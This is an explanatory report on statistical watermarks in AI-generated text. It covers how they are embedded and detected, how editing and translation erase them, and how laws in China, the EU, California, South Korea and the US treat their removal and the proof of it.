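# Legal liability for removing watermarks from AI-generated text: whether it can deter, and the comparison with building and electrical codes

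## Text watermarks and the proposal to punish their removal

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that an AI model chooses. Readers cannot see it, but a detector with the right secret key can find it, which shows that the passage probably came from a particular company's model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all begun to watermark at least some of the text their models write, and European Union law has required machine-readable marks on AI output since August 2026. Enough rewriting destroys the pattern, even if the person rewriting did not mean to hide anything.

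Some people therefore want the law to protect the mark as well as require it. South Korea already requires AI companies to mark what their systems produce. Heon-young Kwon, a professor of information security at Korea University, argued that the law must also be effective against acts that bypass or remove the mark, Digital Today reported. A removal ban makes it unlawful to remove, alter or hide a mark.

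It is unclear whether such a ban could work. Penalties deter people who think they might get caught, but rewriting a marked passage takes little effort and requires no accomplice or special equipment, and the result looks like any other text.

### Watermarks, metadata and labels

AI companies mark content in several ways, and a removal ban would mean something different for each.

A metadata mark is a signed record of origin stored in a file alongside the content. When Claude produces an image file, it attaches a short signed note in C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The note records that Claude made or processed the file, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that attaching it does not change the picture itself. Plain text has nowhere to keep such a note. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*,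 the internet-law scholar Lilian Edwards (2026) points out that copying text from an application into an email or a plain text editor removes all the file's metadata.

A label is a notice that a reader can see or hear, such as a line under an article that credits it to an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives two cases where EU law requires a label: deepfakes, and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. A label is easy to delete, but whoever deletes it has normally seen it and knows it is gone. Users never see a text watermark, so someone can destroy one while editing a paragraph for style and never learn that it was there.

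### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by choosing one token after another. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every candidate token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Either word would fit, so the software uses a random number to choose between them, and a watermark changes where that number comes from.

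The idea goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked it out while on leave at OpenAI. He outlined his scheme in late 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the mathematics.

The provider holds a secret key. Before each new word, its software feeds the last few words of the text and the key into a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random to anyone without the key but are always the same for the same input. The function gives each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1. The software then computes r^(1/p) for each candidate, where p is the probability that the model gave that word, and picks the word with the largest result.

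Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" a probability of 0.4, and the key gives "grey" an r of 0.50 and "overcast" an r of 0.80. "Grey" then scores 0.50^(1/0.6), about 0.31, and "overcast" scores 0.80^(1/0.4), about 0.57, so the sentence continues with "overcast". If the preceding words were different, the numbers would differ and the sentence might continue with "grey".

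The exponent gives each word exactly probability p of being chosen over all the values that r might take, the same as without the watermark, so "grey" still appears six times in ten. Sander and colleagues credit the proof to Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, the OpenAI engineer who built the first prototype. A test by Google seems to support the result in practice. Anthropic recounts that Google served a watermarked model to part of its Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user who removes the watermark would therefore struggle to argue that it made the text worse.

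The detector needs the text and the key to read the mark, but not the user's prompt or the model's probabilities. For each word, it recomputes r from the words just before and adds −ln(1−r) to a running total S. This amount is small when r is low and rises steeply as r nears 1. An r of 0.50 adds 0.69, 0.80 adds 1.61, and 0.99 adds 4.61.

In text that does not carry this particular mark, the r values are as good as random, and the average contribution works out at exactly 1. A passage of n words should therefore score about n. In marked text the chosen words tended to win because their r was high, so the total comes out above n. Unmarked totals have a variance of n too, which means that they typically stray from n by about √n. The detector can thus express the surplus in units of ordinary chance variation:

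z = (S − n)/√n

The size of the surplus depends on how much choice the model had. When two words are equally likely, the model picks the one with the higher r, which adds 1.5 on average instead of the 1 expected in unmarked text. If only one word fits, the model picks it whatever its r, and the average stays at 1. Anthropic's example is Newton's "Principia…", which only "Mathematica" can correctly follow. Mathematics, dense factual prose and much computer code therefore carry a faint mark or none.

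### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real product. Each word of a marked text adds 1.3 on average, a surplus of 0.3. A text would have about that surplus if three words in five were even choices between two candidates and the other two had only one candidate. Someone later edits the text, leaving a quarter of the surplus.

| Length | Expected score if unmarked | Marked, untouched | z | Marked, then edited | z |
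|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 200 | 260 | 4.2 | 215 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 words | 1,000 | 1,300 | 9.5 | 1,075 | 2.4 |

Fewer than one unmarked text in ten thousand would reach a z of 4.2 by chance, and practically none would reach 9.5. A detector set to allow one false alarm in a hundred has a threshold near z = 2.3. After the edit, the short text falls far below that threshold, with a score that about one unmarked text in seven would reach. The long text scores almost exactly at the threshold, and a stricter detector would miss it.

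Extra length can make up for lost signal, but because z grows only with the square root of the number of words, a text that has lost three quarters of its surplus must be sixteen times as long as an untouched one to give the same z. Very short texts are hard to identify even when unaltered. On these assumptions, an untouched passage of 60 words, about the length of a product review, would only just reach the threshold.

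Rewriting weakens the signal because the detector computes each word's r from the words next to it. Changing a word removes its own contribution and disrupts those of nearby words, while the rest of the text scores as before. So, as Aaronson said in 2022, the signal would survive a few insertions and deletions but not a thorough paraphrase.

The systems now in use differ from Aaronson's scheme in detail, so the formula above illustrates the principle but doesn't describe their detectors. One drawback of his scheme is that the same prompt with the same key always gives the same text. Claude uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text, which avoids this with "tournament sampling", where candidate words compete in rounds decided by keyed scores. OpenAI's method, textGrain, shifts the odds but leaves some of the draw to chance. Its first author, Li Xiang, explained it in an interview with 樊 (2026),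 *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, for the newspaper *China Science Daily*. If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely after "the weather today is very", half of the possible keys give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%, so the two words remain equally likely on average across all keys.

OpenAI has published tests of such a method on real text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target of one false alarm in a hundred, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics. In OpenAI's tests of edited 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when a tenth of the words changed, and to 17% when a quarter did.

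Other developers report stronger detectors for unedited text. The French company Mistral published its method on 2 December 2026, and its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% with one false alarm in a thousand. Such detectors reduce the problem of short passages, but they help much less when someone has replaced the text's words.

### Innocent loss

Much of what destroys a watermark is everyday work on a document. Innocent loss is the disappearance of a mark through ordinary editing, translation or copying, with no aim of hiding where the text came from. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists most of the usual causes:

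- Someone edits or paraphrases the text heavily. Light editing probably leaves part of the pattern in place.
- Someone translates it. The pattern lies in particular words, and a translation keeps none of them. If Claude does the translating, though, the result carries a new Claude watermark, because Claude has chosen every word.
- Someone quotes a paragraph from a marked report, and the paragraph is too short to test.
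- A writer works marked passages into a longer document, where the unmarked words dilute the score. Newer detectors cope better with this. The one that Sander and colleagues built searches for marked stretches within a document, and still found them with confidence when the surrounding text had diluted them tenfold.
- For metadata marks, it is enough to convert the file, save it again or take a screenshot. Edwards mentions that she strips the metadata every time she prepares a Word document for posting online.

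When someone copies and pastes text, a text watermark is copied along with the words, but a metadata mark stays in the old file.

Some AI text never had a detectable watermark. The model may predate watermarking, the product may not support it, or the model may have written too few of the words for a watermark to be detectable, as when it only proofreads.

A detector is therefore of limited use in enforcing a removal ban. When it finds no watermark, the value of z doesn't distinguish between a human author, an unmarked model, innocent loss and deliberate removal. A law that punished people whenever a watermark was lost would catch many translators and copy editors. So a workable ban has to require ill intent, meaning something like knowledge that the removal will deceive, and the watermark provides no evidence of that.

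### Which models mark their text, and who can check

OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark in 2022 but did not use it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls that the company's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor that did not do it. Google went first, and has been adding its SynthID watermark to Gemini's text since 2024. Information Age reported that by August 2026 Google was marking most of the text its AI systems generate.

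Anthropic followed in the summer of 2026. As of December 2026, its list of models with text watermarks runs from the older Claude Opus 3 to the current Claude Fable 5.2. The watermarks apply worldwide and, for nearly all of these models, also when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six older models under some developer settings.

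OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 5 October 2026 it announced that eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant, would carry a watermark in the European Union "over the coming weeks". Business customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Rijo reports that the company told users it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations". A ChatGPT user outside the European Union may therefore have no watermark to remove.

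Watermarks have spread much faster than the tools for detecting them. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil-society groups can ask for access, as can selected businesses that must check their own output. In August, Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to detect Claude's watermark, but so far that has not happened. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector case by case, and says it keeps the tool off the public web because it could miss watermarks or raise false alarms.

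Writers disagree about whether Google's detector is open to the public. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it public, while Aaronson writes that Google "heavily restricted" who can use it, which frustrated colleagues who wanted to check their students' work. Aaronson is probably right, because the Substack writer mvidmar found that Google's detection portal still had a waiting list in May 2026, a year after its launch, and was open only to journalists, researchers and media professionals.

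An ordinary reader who suspects that a text came from an AI system generally cannot test it for a watermark. Even people with access to detectors must run each company's separately, because each detector recognises only its own company's key. A positive result links the text to a model but does not show who used it. Neither Anthropic's watermark nor OpenAI's detector identifies the user.

A provider could in principle detect more of its model's text by storing everything the model writes and searching the store later, because editing a copy would not change the stored original. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and thought it might be necessary in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement, but he saw two problems. Answering questions about one text could expose how other people had used the system, and finding a match would not show whether only the model would have produced the text or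 anybody might have, as with a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

### The critics' argument and the comparison with codes

Aaronson says the main technical drawback of schemes like his is that the watermarks are easy to remove. He expects newer methods, which mark a text's underlying ideas instead of its individual words, to make removal much harder. But he also cites a theoretical result by Barak and colleagues suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be completely foolproof.

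Critics judge watermarking more harshly because of the same weakness. In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, the security specialists Gleichauf and Geer (2024) argue from experience in their own field, where defeating a protection often takes less effort than building it. They add that a well-designed defence lets its owner tell when it has broken, whereas nothing alerts the owner when a watermark is missing. They also doubt that any rule can control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a mark, or uncooperative governments. The digital-rights group EFF makes the last point too, and calls watermarking an "easy-sounding fix" for disinformation.

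Gleichauf and Geer's 2024 case is partly outdated. They thought that passages under 1,000 words would be a challenge, but OpenAI's detector now finds most untouched 300-word passages. Their objection about circumvention is much less dated, as the drop to 17% shows.

These arguments against relying on marks also suggest an argument against banning their removal. To enforce the ban, someone must notice that a mark is missing, prove that a particular person removed it in order to deceive, and be able to take legal action against that person. If each of these is unlikely, even a heavy penalty poses little risk in practice. The most determined deceivers may not face even that risk, because someone who starts with an unmarked open-weight model has no mark to remove.

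Those more optimistic about watermarks reply that most people are not determined deceivers. Mowshowitz, who defends watermarking but does not discuss a ban on removal, expects removal to stay uncommon because it takes extra effort and shows a guilty mind. As informal evidence, he says that almost nobody checks a text with Pangram, a commercial detector that works from style, before passing it off as their own, although anyone can. Edwards, writing after a developer had released a removal tool that August, also expects unscrupulous users to evade watermarks and ordinary users to leave them alone. She adds that proof of using such a tool would be "quite a smoking gun" for consumer-protection authorities and copyright lawyers.

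Defenders of a ban can extend this argument by comparing the ban to building and electrical codes. A homeowner can install a socket in breach of the code in an afternoon, and nobody will see the wiring once it is plastered over. Few people conclude that electrical codes are useless, because electricians and builders do much of the work and have a livelihood to lose, and the code defines proper work. On this view, a removal ban could miss the lone forger and still govern what publishers, employers and software companies do with marked text. The comparison holds only if people with something to lose handle much of the writing that matters, and if somebody can inspect it.

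## What current laws forbid and whom they bind

China forbids anyone to maliciously remove the marks on AI-generated content. The European Union, California and South Korea have no equivalent ban. Their laws mainly require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and some add duties for online platforms or for people who publish AI-written text. Removing a watermark from text breaks none of these laws, although publishing the result may be unlawful.

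The rules also differ in the state of mind they require, in their penalties and in whether they cover text at all.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids or requires | State of mind | Penalty | In force | Text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep synthesis provisions, Article 18 | Everyone | Forbids removing, altering or hiding labels by technical means | None stated | Left to other laws | January 2023 | Yes |
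| China, labelling measures, Article 10 | Everyone | Forbids removing, altering, forging or hiding labels, and supplying tools for it | Malice | Left to other laws | 1 September 2025 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers | Requires machine-readable marks | None, but intent affects the fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026; older systems 2 December | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Requires labels on deepfakes and some published text | None, but intent affects the fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026 | On matters of public interest, with an exemption |
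| EU Code of Practice, Measure 1.2 | Companies that sign | Requires terms of use that ban removal of metadata marks; forbids offering circumvention tools | Intentional removal; tools made for the purpose | None of its own | Published June 2026 | Terms: only text in files. Tools: yes |
| California, SB 942 | Providers with over a million monthly users | Requires hidden marks | None stated | $5,000 per violation per day | 2 August 2026 | No |
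| California, AB 853 | Large online platforms | Forbids stripping records of origin | Knowledge | $5,000 per violation per day | 1 January 2027 | Not text watermarks at present |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Requires notices and labels | None stated | Up to 30 million won | 22 January 2026 | Yes |
| US, COPIED Act | Everyone | Would forbid removing records of origin | Knowledge, plus a deceptive or unfair practice | Federal and state enforcement | Proposal | Yes |

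### Who has to mark text

A ban on removing watermarks protects only marks that exist. In Europe, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

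The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty as requiring marks to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the duty means. EU law thus treats removal largely as an engineering problem for the provider. But providers do not have to use techniques that do not yet exist, so a text watermark that a thorough rewrite destroys can probably still comply.

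The European Commission does not require a mark on very short outputs such as image captions, on source code, or on text that AI has edited without changing its substance or style, such as by correcting grammar. It puts AI translation in the same group as this light editing. A user can therefore turn a watermarked English article into an unmarked French one, using a translation service that adds no mark, without anybody breaching Article 50(2). Claude's translations do carry a watermark, but on the Commission's reading the Act does not require one.

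Open-weight models leave a larger gap. The duty to mark output under Article 50 covers AI systems, including those released under an open-source licence, but a model on its own is not a system. Someone who only publishes a model's parameters therefore has no duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages such developers to build marking in. A company that turns the model into a chatbot for the European market becomes a provider and must mark the chatbot's text, but people with the skill to run the model themselves can still get unmarked text.

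California's position on text has caused some confusion. Its marking law, SB 942, applies to providers whose publicly accessible systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. The law's definition of a generative AI system, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *AB 2713* (2026), includes systems that produce text. An earlier draft of SB 942, *CA SB942*, would also have required providers to offer a tool for detecting AI-written text.

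The enacted duties are narrower than the definition, which decides which companies the law covers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires marks only in "image, video, or audio content", or a combination of these, and the *California AI Transparency Act* limits the detection tool in the same way. According to LexBlog, legislators removed the word "text" from the substantive provisions. So ChatGPT's maker must mark a picture for Californian users but not an essay.

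For the media that SB 942 covers, the hidden mark must convey the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible and reasonable. Providers must also give users the option of a visible label that is permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove. A provider that licenses its system to another company must pass the duty on by contract (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). These rules do not prohibit users from removing the mark afterwards.

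South Korea's AI Basic Act covers text and, since January 2026, has required AI businesses to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI, to indicate that its output comes from such a system, and to disclose realistic deepfakes clearly. Businesses that fail to give the advance notice or defy an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The Act does not require ordinary users to leave the mark intact, and Heon-young Kwon wants lawmakers to add that requirement.

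### Bans on removing a mark

China has banned the removal of required labels since January 2023, when its provisions on "deep synthesis" took effect. The term covers technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Article 18 forbids any organisation or individual to use technical means to delete, alter or conceal the labels that the provisions require. It does not mention intent. On a literal reading, an editor who ran a marked text through rewriting software could breach Article 18 without knowing it was marked.

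The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) add the mental element missing from the 2023 provisions. In an unofficial English translation, Article 10 provides that labels must not be "maliciously deleted, altered, fabricated, or concealed by any organization or individual". The word "maliciously" should exclude innocent loss, but the Measures do not define it. It could mean intending to deceive readers, intending to cause harm, or simply knowing that one has no good reason to remove the label. The Measures build on the 2023 provisions without repealing them, so the broader wording of Article 18 in those provisions still applies.

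It is less clear that these bans protect a text watermark. Article 10 covers the explicit and implicit labels "provided for in these Measures". Explicit labels are notices that users can perceive, placed at the beginning, middle or end of a text. Implicit labels are technical marks in a file's data that users cannot easily perceive. Providers must put an implicit label in the file's metadata, and the Measures encourage them to add others "in forms such as digital watermarks". A statistical pattern in word choices arguably counts as such a watermark. But providers don't have to add one, and a defendant could argue that a pattern in the words is not a label in the file's data.

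The ban applies much more clearly to the visible notice, and malice would be easier to prove because whoever deletes a notice has normally seen it. A text without a notice may still be lawful, because Article 9 lets a user ask the provider for a version without an explicit label. The provider may agree once the service agreement sets out the user's own labelling duties, and it must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

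Article 13 of the Measures directs the regulators for the internet, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting to handle violations under other laws, so the Measures alone do not specify the penalty for removing a watermark.

The EU's AI Act has no counterpart to Article 10. The closest equivalent is a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drew up to help companies comply with the Act's Article 50. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate a month later. Companies have a practical reason to sign, because regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies must show by their own means that they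 comply and can expect more requests for information.

Measure 1.2 of the Code, titled "Non-removal of markings", works mainly through contracts. A provider that signs the Code must include a clause in its terms of use, acceptable use policy or documentation prohibiting "the intentional removal of or tampering with metadata markings" by deployers or any third party. The clause must allow legitimate processing in good faith, such as updating metadata to keep it accurate, as well as security audits and research. For open-source systems and models, it is enough to alert users to the practice in the documentation.

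The word "metadata" excludes text watermarks from the mandatory clause, so the clause does not protect the only mark that a chatbot's plain text can carry. Elsewhere in the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues distinguish "containerised" text, such as that in a Word document, a PDF or an HTML file, from "free-form" text, such as an answer in a chat window. Free-form text has no metadata, so the Code lets providers mark it with a watermark alone, which they must apply to passages of more than 200 tokens.

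Suppose an employee downloads an AI-written report as a PDF, strips the record of origin from the file and then rewrites every sentence. If the provider's terms include only the wording that the Code requires, only stripping the record breaches them. A provider could write a broader clause that also covers watermarks. The Code's drafters may have stopped short of that because intentionally removing metadata is a fairly distinct act, while a ban on disturbing a text watermark would be hard to separate from a ban on editing.

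Even for files, the clause is weaker than a law. Terms of use normally bind only people who have accepted them. A colleague who receives the PDF by email has made no agreement with the provider, regardless of the clause's wording about third parties. The Code sets no penalty for users who breach the terms, so the most likely sanction is that the provider closes their account. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee downstream compliance, and the Code does not hold signatories responsible for it.

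Signatories do accept one direct duty not to remove marks, though it too covers only metadata. When a user feeds a marked file into a signatory's system and the system transforms it, the signatory must make its best efforts to keep the existing metadata, as far as that is feasible and open standards make the marks recognisable. For example, an AI tool that turns a marked report into a slide deck should copy the record of origin into the deck.

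In the United States, the nearest proposal to a general removal ban is the COPIED Act, which senators of both parties reintroduced in April 2025. It would forbid anyone to knowingly remove, alter or disable information about a work's origin, including records attached to text, to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, and state attorneys general could bring cases. The bill's test is easier to apply than China's "malicious" standard because American courts have long experience with deceptive practices. But the bill would not cover much of what worries teachers, since a student who disguises an AI-written essay is not normally engaged in commerce. Neither the COPIED Act nor the separately proposed AI Labeling Act of 2026 has become law. Existing copyright law forbids some removal of ownership information, but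 for a different purpose.

### Bans on removal tools

China's Article 10 also forbids anyone to provide tools or services that help others remove labels maliciously. This rule may be easier to enforce than the ban on removal, because a seller has to advertise and so leaves evidence of what the tool is for. But the rule still depends on malice, and ordinary rewriting software destroys watermarks as a side effect. A seller who promotes such software as a way to improve style could say they did not intend to help anyone remove labels maliciously.

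Measure 1.2 of the EU's Code of Practice has a similar rule. Signatories may not offer or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" on AI content, wording broad enough to cover text watermarks. But the rule binds only companies that have signed, which are the ones least likely to sell such tools. It does not bind an independent developer who publishes a watermark remover. The word "purpose" also protects general chatbots, which will paraphrase a text on request but have many other uses.

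Article 50(2) may have more effect on commercial removal tools than the Code does, although it never mentions them. Many of these tools are AI systems that rewrite text. The European Commission lists paraphrasing that alters style, structure and meaning, beyond grammar and minor polishing, among the changes that require a mark. A company that sells a service in the EU that paraphrases to this extent is a provider and must watermark the rewritten text. A user might remove Claude's watermark this way and receive the paraphraser's watermark in its place. A provider whose tool delivers unmarked text would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

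That argument may not cover every tool. One that swaps words by fixed rules may not count as an AI system, and one that changes only minor points of style may fall under the exception for standard editing. In OpenAI's tests, changing a quarter of the words hid most watermarks. A paraphraser could perhaps change that many while keeping the meaning and structure intact, and its seller would then argue that the text needs no new mark.

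### Platforms that strip marks

Online platforms can remove marks on a far larger scale than any individual, often because their software discards metadata when it processes an upload. California's AB 853, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses this for social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines that had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises the rule as a ban on "knowingly stripping any system provenance data or digital signature" from content that users upload or that the platform distributes, to the extent that avoiding this is technically feasible. System provenance data is information that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user and that concerns either the content's authenticity or the device, system or service that made it.

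California's marking duty is limited to images, video and audio, but this ban refers simply to "content". It could therefore protect a signed record of origin in a PDF on a file-sharing site. The law's definition of provenance data includes data embedded in the content itself, but the ban protects only data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, so it probably doesn't protect text watermarks. When Bontcheva and colleagues completed the EU's Code in June 2026, they found that such standards existed for signed metadata but not yet for other kinds of mark.

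The ban is more useful for images and documents that carry metadata than for text, because a platform that copies a post word for word keeps the text's watermark. In April 2026 the committee proposed extending the ban to files that users download from a platform.

From the same date, AB 853 also prohibits websites that host AI systems from knowingly making available a system that does not place the disclosures required by California law. The law requires disclosures only in images, video and audio, so the prohibition is hard to apply to an open-weight model that produces only text.

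The EU's AI Act imposes no duty on platforms that only distribute other people's content. The European Commission says these platforms are neither providers nor deployers, but it "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation, and marks can help them do so.

Chinese platforms must label content according to the evidence that it is AI-generated. Inside Privacy (2025) describes three categories. If a file's metadata contains an implicit label, the platform adds a visible notice that the content is AI-generated. If the metadata has no label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform adds a notice that it may be. If there is neither a metadata label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it adds a notice that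 the content is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases the platform also writes its own record into the metadata. A post may therefore still receive a notice after someone strips its metadata, if the platform recognises the text as AI-generated.

### Publishing without disclosure

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI in a professional capacity, to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated text. This duty applies whether or not a hidden mark survives. If an employee writes the text on a company's behalf, the company is the deployer. Deployers face the same maximum fines as providers.

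For text, the duty has two main conditions. First, the deployer must have published the text, which the European Commission takes to mean making it accessible to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers, so internal memos and advice to a client do not count. Second, the text must aim to inform the public on a matter of public interest, which the Commission interprets broadly. Its examples include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a council decision, a storm warning on social media, and a listed company's report to investors. Fantasy novels and most product descriptions do not qualify.

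The duty does not cover private use. The Commission gives the example of students who use AI to write their homework. A student who rewrites a chatbot's essay to hide its origin may break the school's rules but does not breach Article 50.

The exemption for reviewed text is even wider. A deployer need not label a text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or cursory approval is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor approves the text, the exemption lapses and the publisher must label the text or review it again.

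Under the Code of Practice, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy that names whoever is responsible and outlines the staff and procedures for review. They do not have to document each review, but their contact details must be public so that readers at least know whom to hold to account.

China's Measures contain no comparable exemption. Under Article 10, users who publish AI-generated content through an online platform must declare it and apply the platform's label, whether or not they have checked the content or publish professionally.

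These laws can treat the same act differently. Suppose a freelance health writer asks a chatbot for a 1,000-word article on diets and heart disease, rewrites it until no detector can find the watermark, and posts it under her own name. California's SB 942 does not apply to her, because she is not a provider and the article is text. South Korea's Act imposes no duty on her as a user of the chatbot. In the EU she counts as a deployer, because freelance work is professional, and her article is about public health, which is a matter of public interest. If she knows the field, has checked the facts and takes editorial responsibility, she may publish without a label, even though she removed the watermark. If she only changed words to fool the detector, she has to label the article or risk a fine.

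In China she would have to declare the article in either case. Her rewriting could be a second breach if the watermark counts as a label and a regulator could show that she rewrote the article with malice. A European case would depend on how she reviewed the article.

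## How a removal could be discovered

A Chinese regulator who suspected the freelance health writer of removing a watermark would have to prove five facts before considering her motives. Each fact requires a different kind of evidence, and that evidence could have its own innocent explanation.

| Fact to prove | Evidence that could prove it | What else might explain the case |
|---|---|---|
| A watermarking model produced the text | Chat history in the user's account, the provider's log of outputs | A person or an unmarked model wrote it |
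| The text carried a detectable watermark | An earlier copy that tests positive | The passage was too short or too predictable to hold one |
| The published version has none | A detector result on that version | The detector missed a faint watermark |
| Someone removed it | Edit history, an account with or payment to a removal tool, messages | Ordinary editing or translation destroyed it |
| The accused was that person | Log-in and device records, witnesses, an admission | An editor, colleague or client also had the file |

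The most useful evidence is an earlier copy that still carries the watermark, perhaps in a drafts folder, an email attachment or a saved chat. Testing both it and the published version could establish the first three facts together. Under the EU's Code of Practice, anyone who runs a signatory's detector can ask for a digitally signed result. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, the signed result must include a timestamp and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a character. An investigator can then show a court which text the detector examined and when.

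A positive test on the earlier copy doesn't show that the model was the original author. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", partly because people ask Claude to translate or proofread their own work. That matters less for a removal ban, which protects the mark regardless of who had the ideas. Forgery could be a bigger problem. Kevin Meyer's *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers* cites research in which attackers collected enough watermarked output to work out the pattern and add it to text the model never wrote. An accused person could claim that someone had planted the marked copy.

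Edit histories can be strong evidence of how a watermark disappeared. A word processor that saves versions might show that someone pasted in a thousand words at once and replaced them all with a reworded version two minutes later. A writer who revised the same passage over an afternoon would leave a different record. Proof that the accused used a dedicated removal tool would be stronger still.

Even good records can mislead an investigator who doesn't have the edit history. Meyer, who grew up in a Spanish-speaking country, has Claude clean up his English and then makes each correction by hand in his own editor. His Claude account could well hold a watermarked version of an article that he later publishes without a detectable watermark. To an investigator with only those two texts, he would appear to have removed the watermark, even though he built the published article from his own draft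 and it never had one.

### Why a missing watermark proves little

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a university receives 1,000 essays and its watermark detector makes no mistakes. Students wrote 600 of the essays unaided. Another 200 still carry a watermark, and 100 come from models that don't add one. For 60 essays, students rewrote watermarked text by hand until the watermark disappeared. For the last 40, they removed the watermark with a tool.

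The university sees only that 800 essays have no watermark. Students removed the watermarks from 40 of them, so an investigator who accused the author of every unmarked essay would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

It might then try a style-based detector, which looks for habits typical of AI prose and needs neither a watermark nor a key. Assume this detector flags 1% of the human essays, 30% of the AI essays that students rewrote by hand, and 90% of the other unmarked AI essays.

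| Origin of the essay | Without a watermark | Flagged by style |
|---|---|---|
| Student, unaided | 600 | 6 |
| Unmarked model | 100 | 90 |
| Marked model, rewritten by hand | 60 | 18 |
| Marked model, stripped with a tool | 40 | 36 |
| Total | 800 | 150 |

Of the 150 flagged essays, 36 (24%) had their watermarks stripped. The detector's flags were mostly correct, since 144 of the 150 students had used AI, but most of the flagged essays came from models that left no watermark to strip. Even if the detector never flagged a human writer, the share would rise only to 25%.

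Finding out which model wrote each essay would help much more. If account records showed which flagged essays came from a watermarking model, only 54 candidates would remain, and two-thirds of them would be stripped essays. Edit histories could then separate these from the hand-rewritten ones. According to Mowshowitz, the software behind Pangram can tell AI models apart but does not show users which model it identified. Even knowing the model would sometimes not be enough, because the same ChatGPT model may watermark an essay in Paris but not in New York.

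A missing watermark can also help the person who removed it. Mowshowitz's main worry about watermarking is that such people will offer the negative test result as a defence. Edwards expects lawyers to argue either way about whether a missing watermark suggests AI authorship, depending on what suits the client.

### How accurate style-based detectors are

The example's 1% false-alarm rate is higher than that of the best current products, at least on long English text. The research group Epoch AI tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Zero errors in 495 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, but a larger test suggests a lower rate for Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues,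 2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022.

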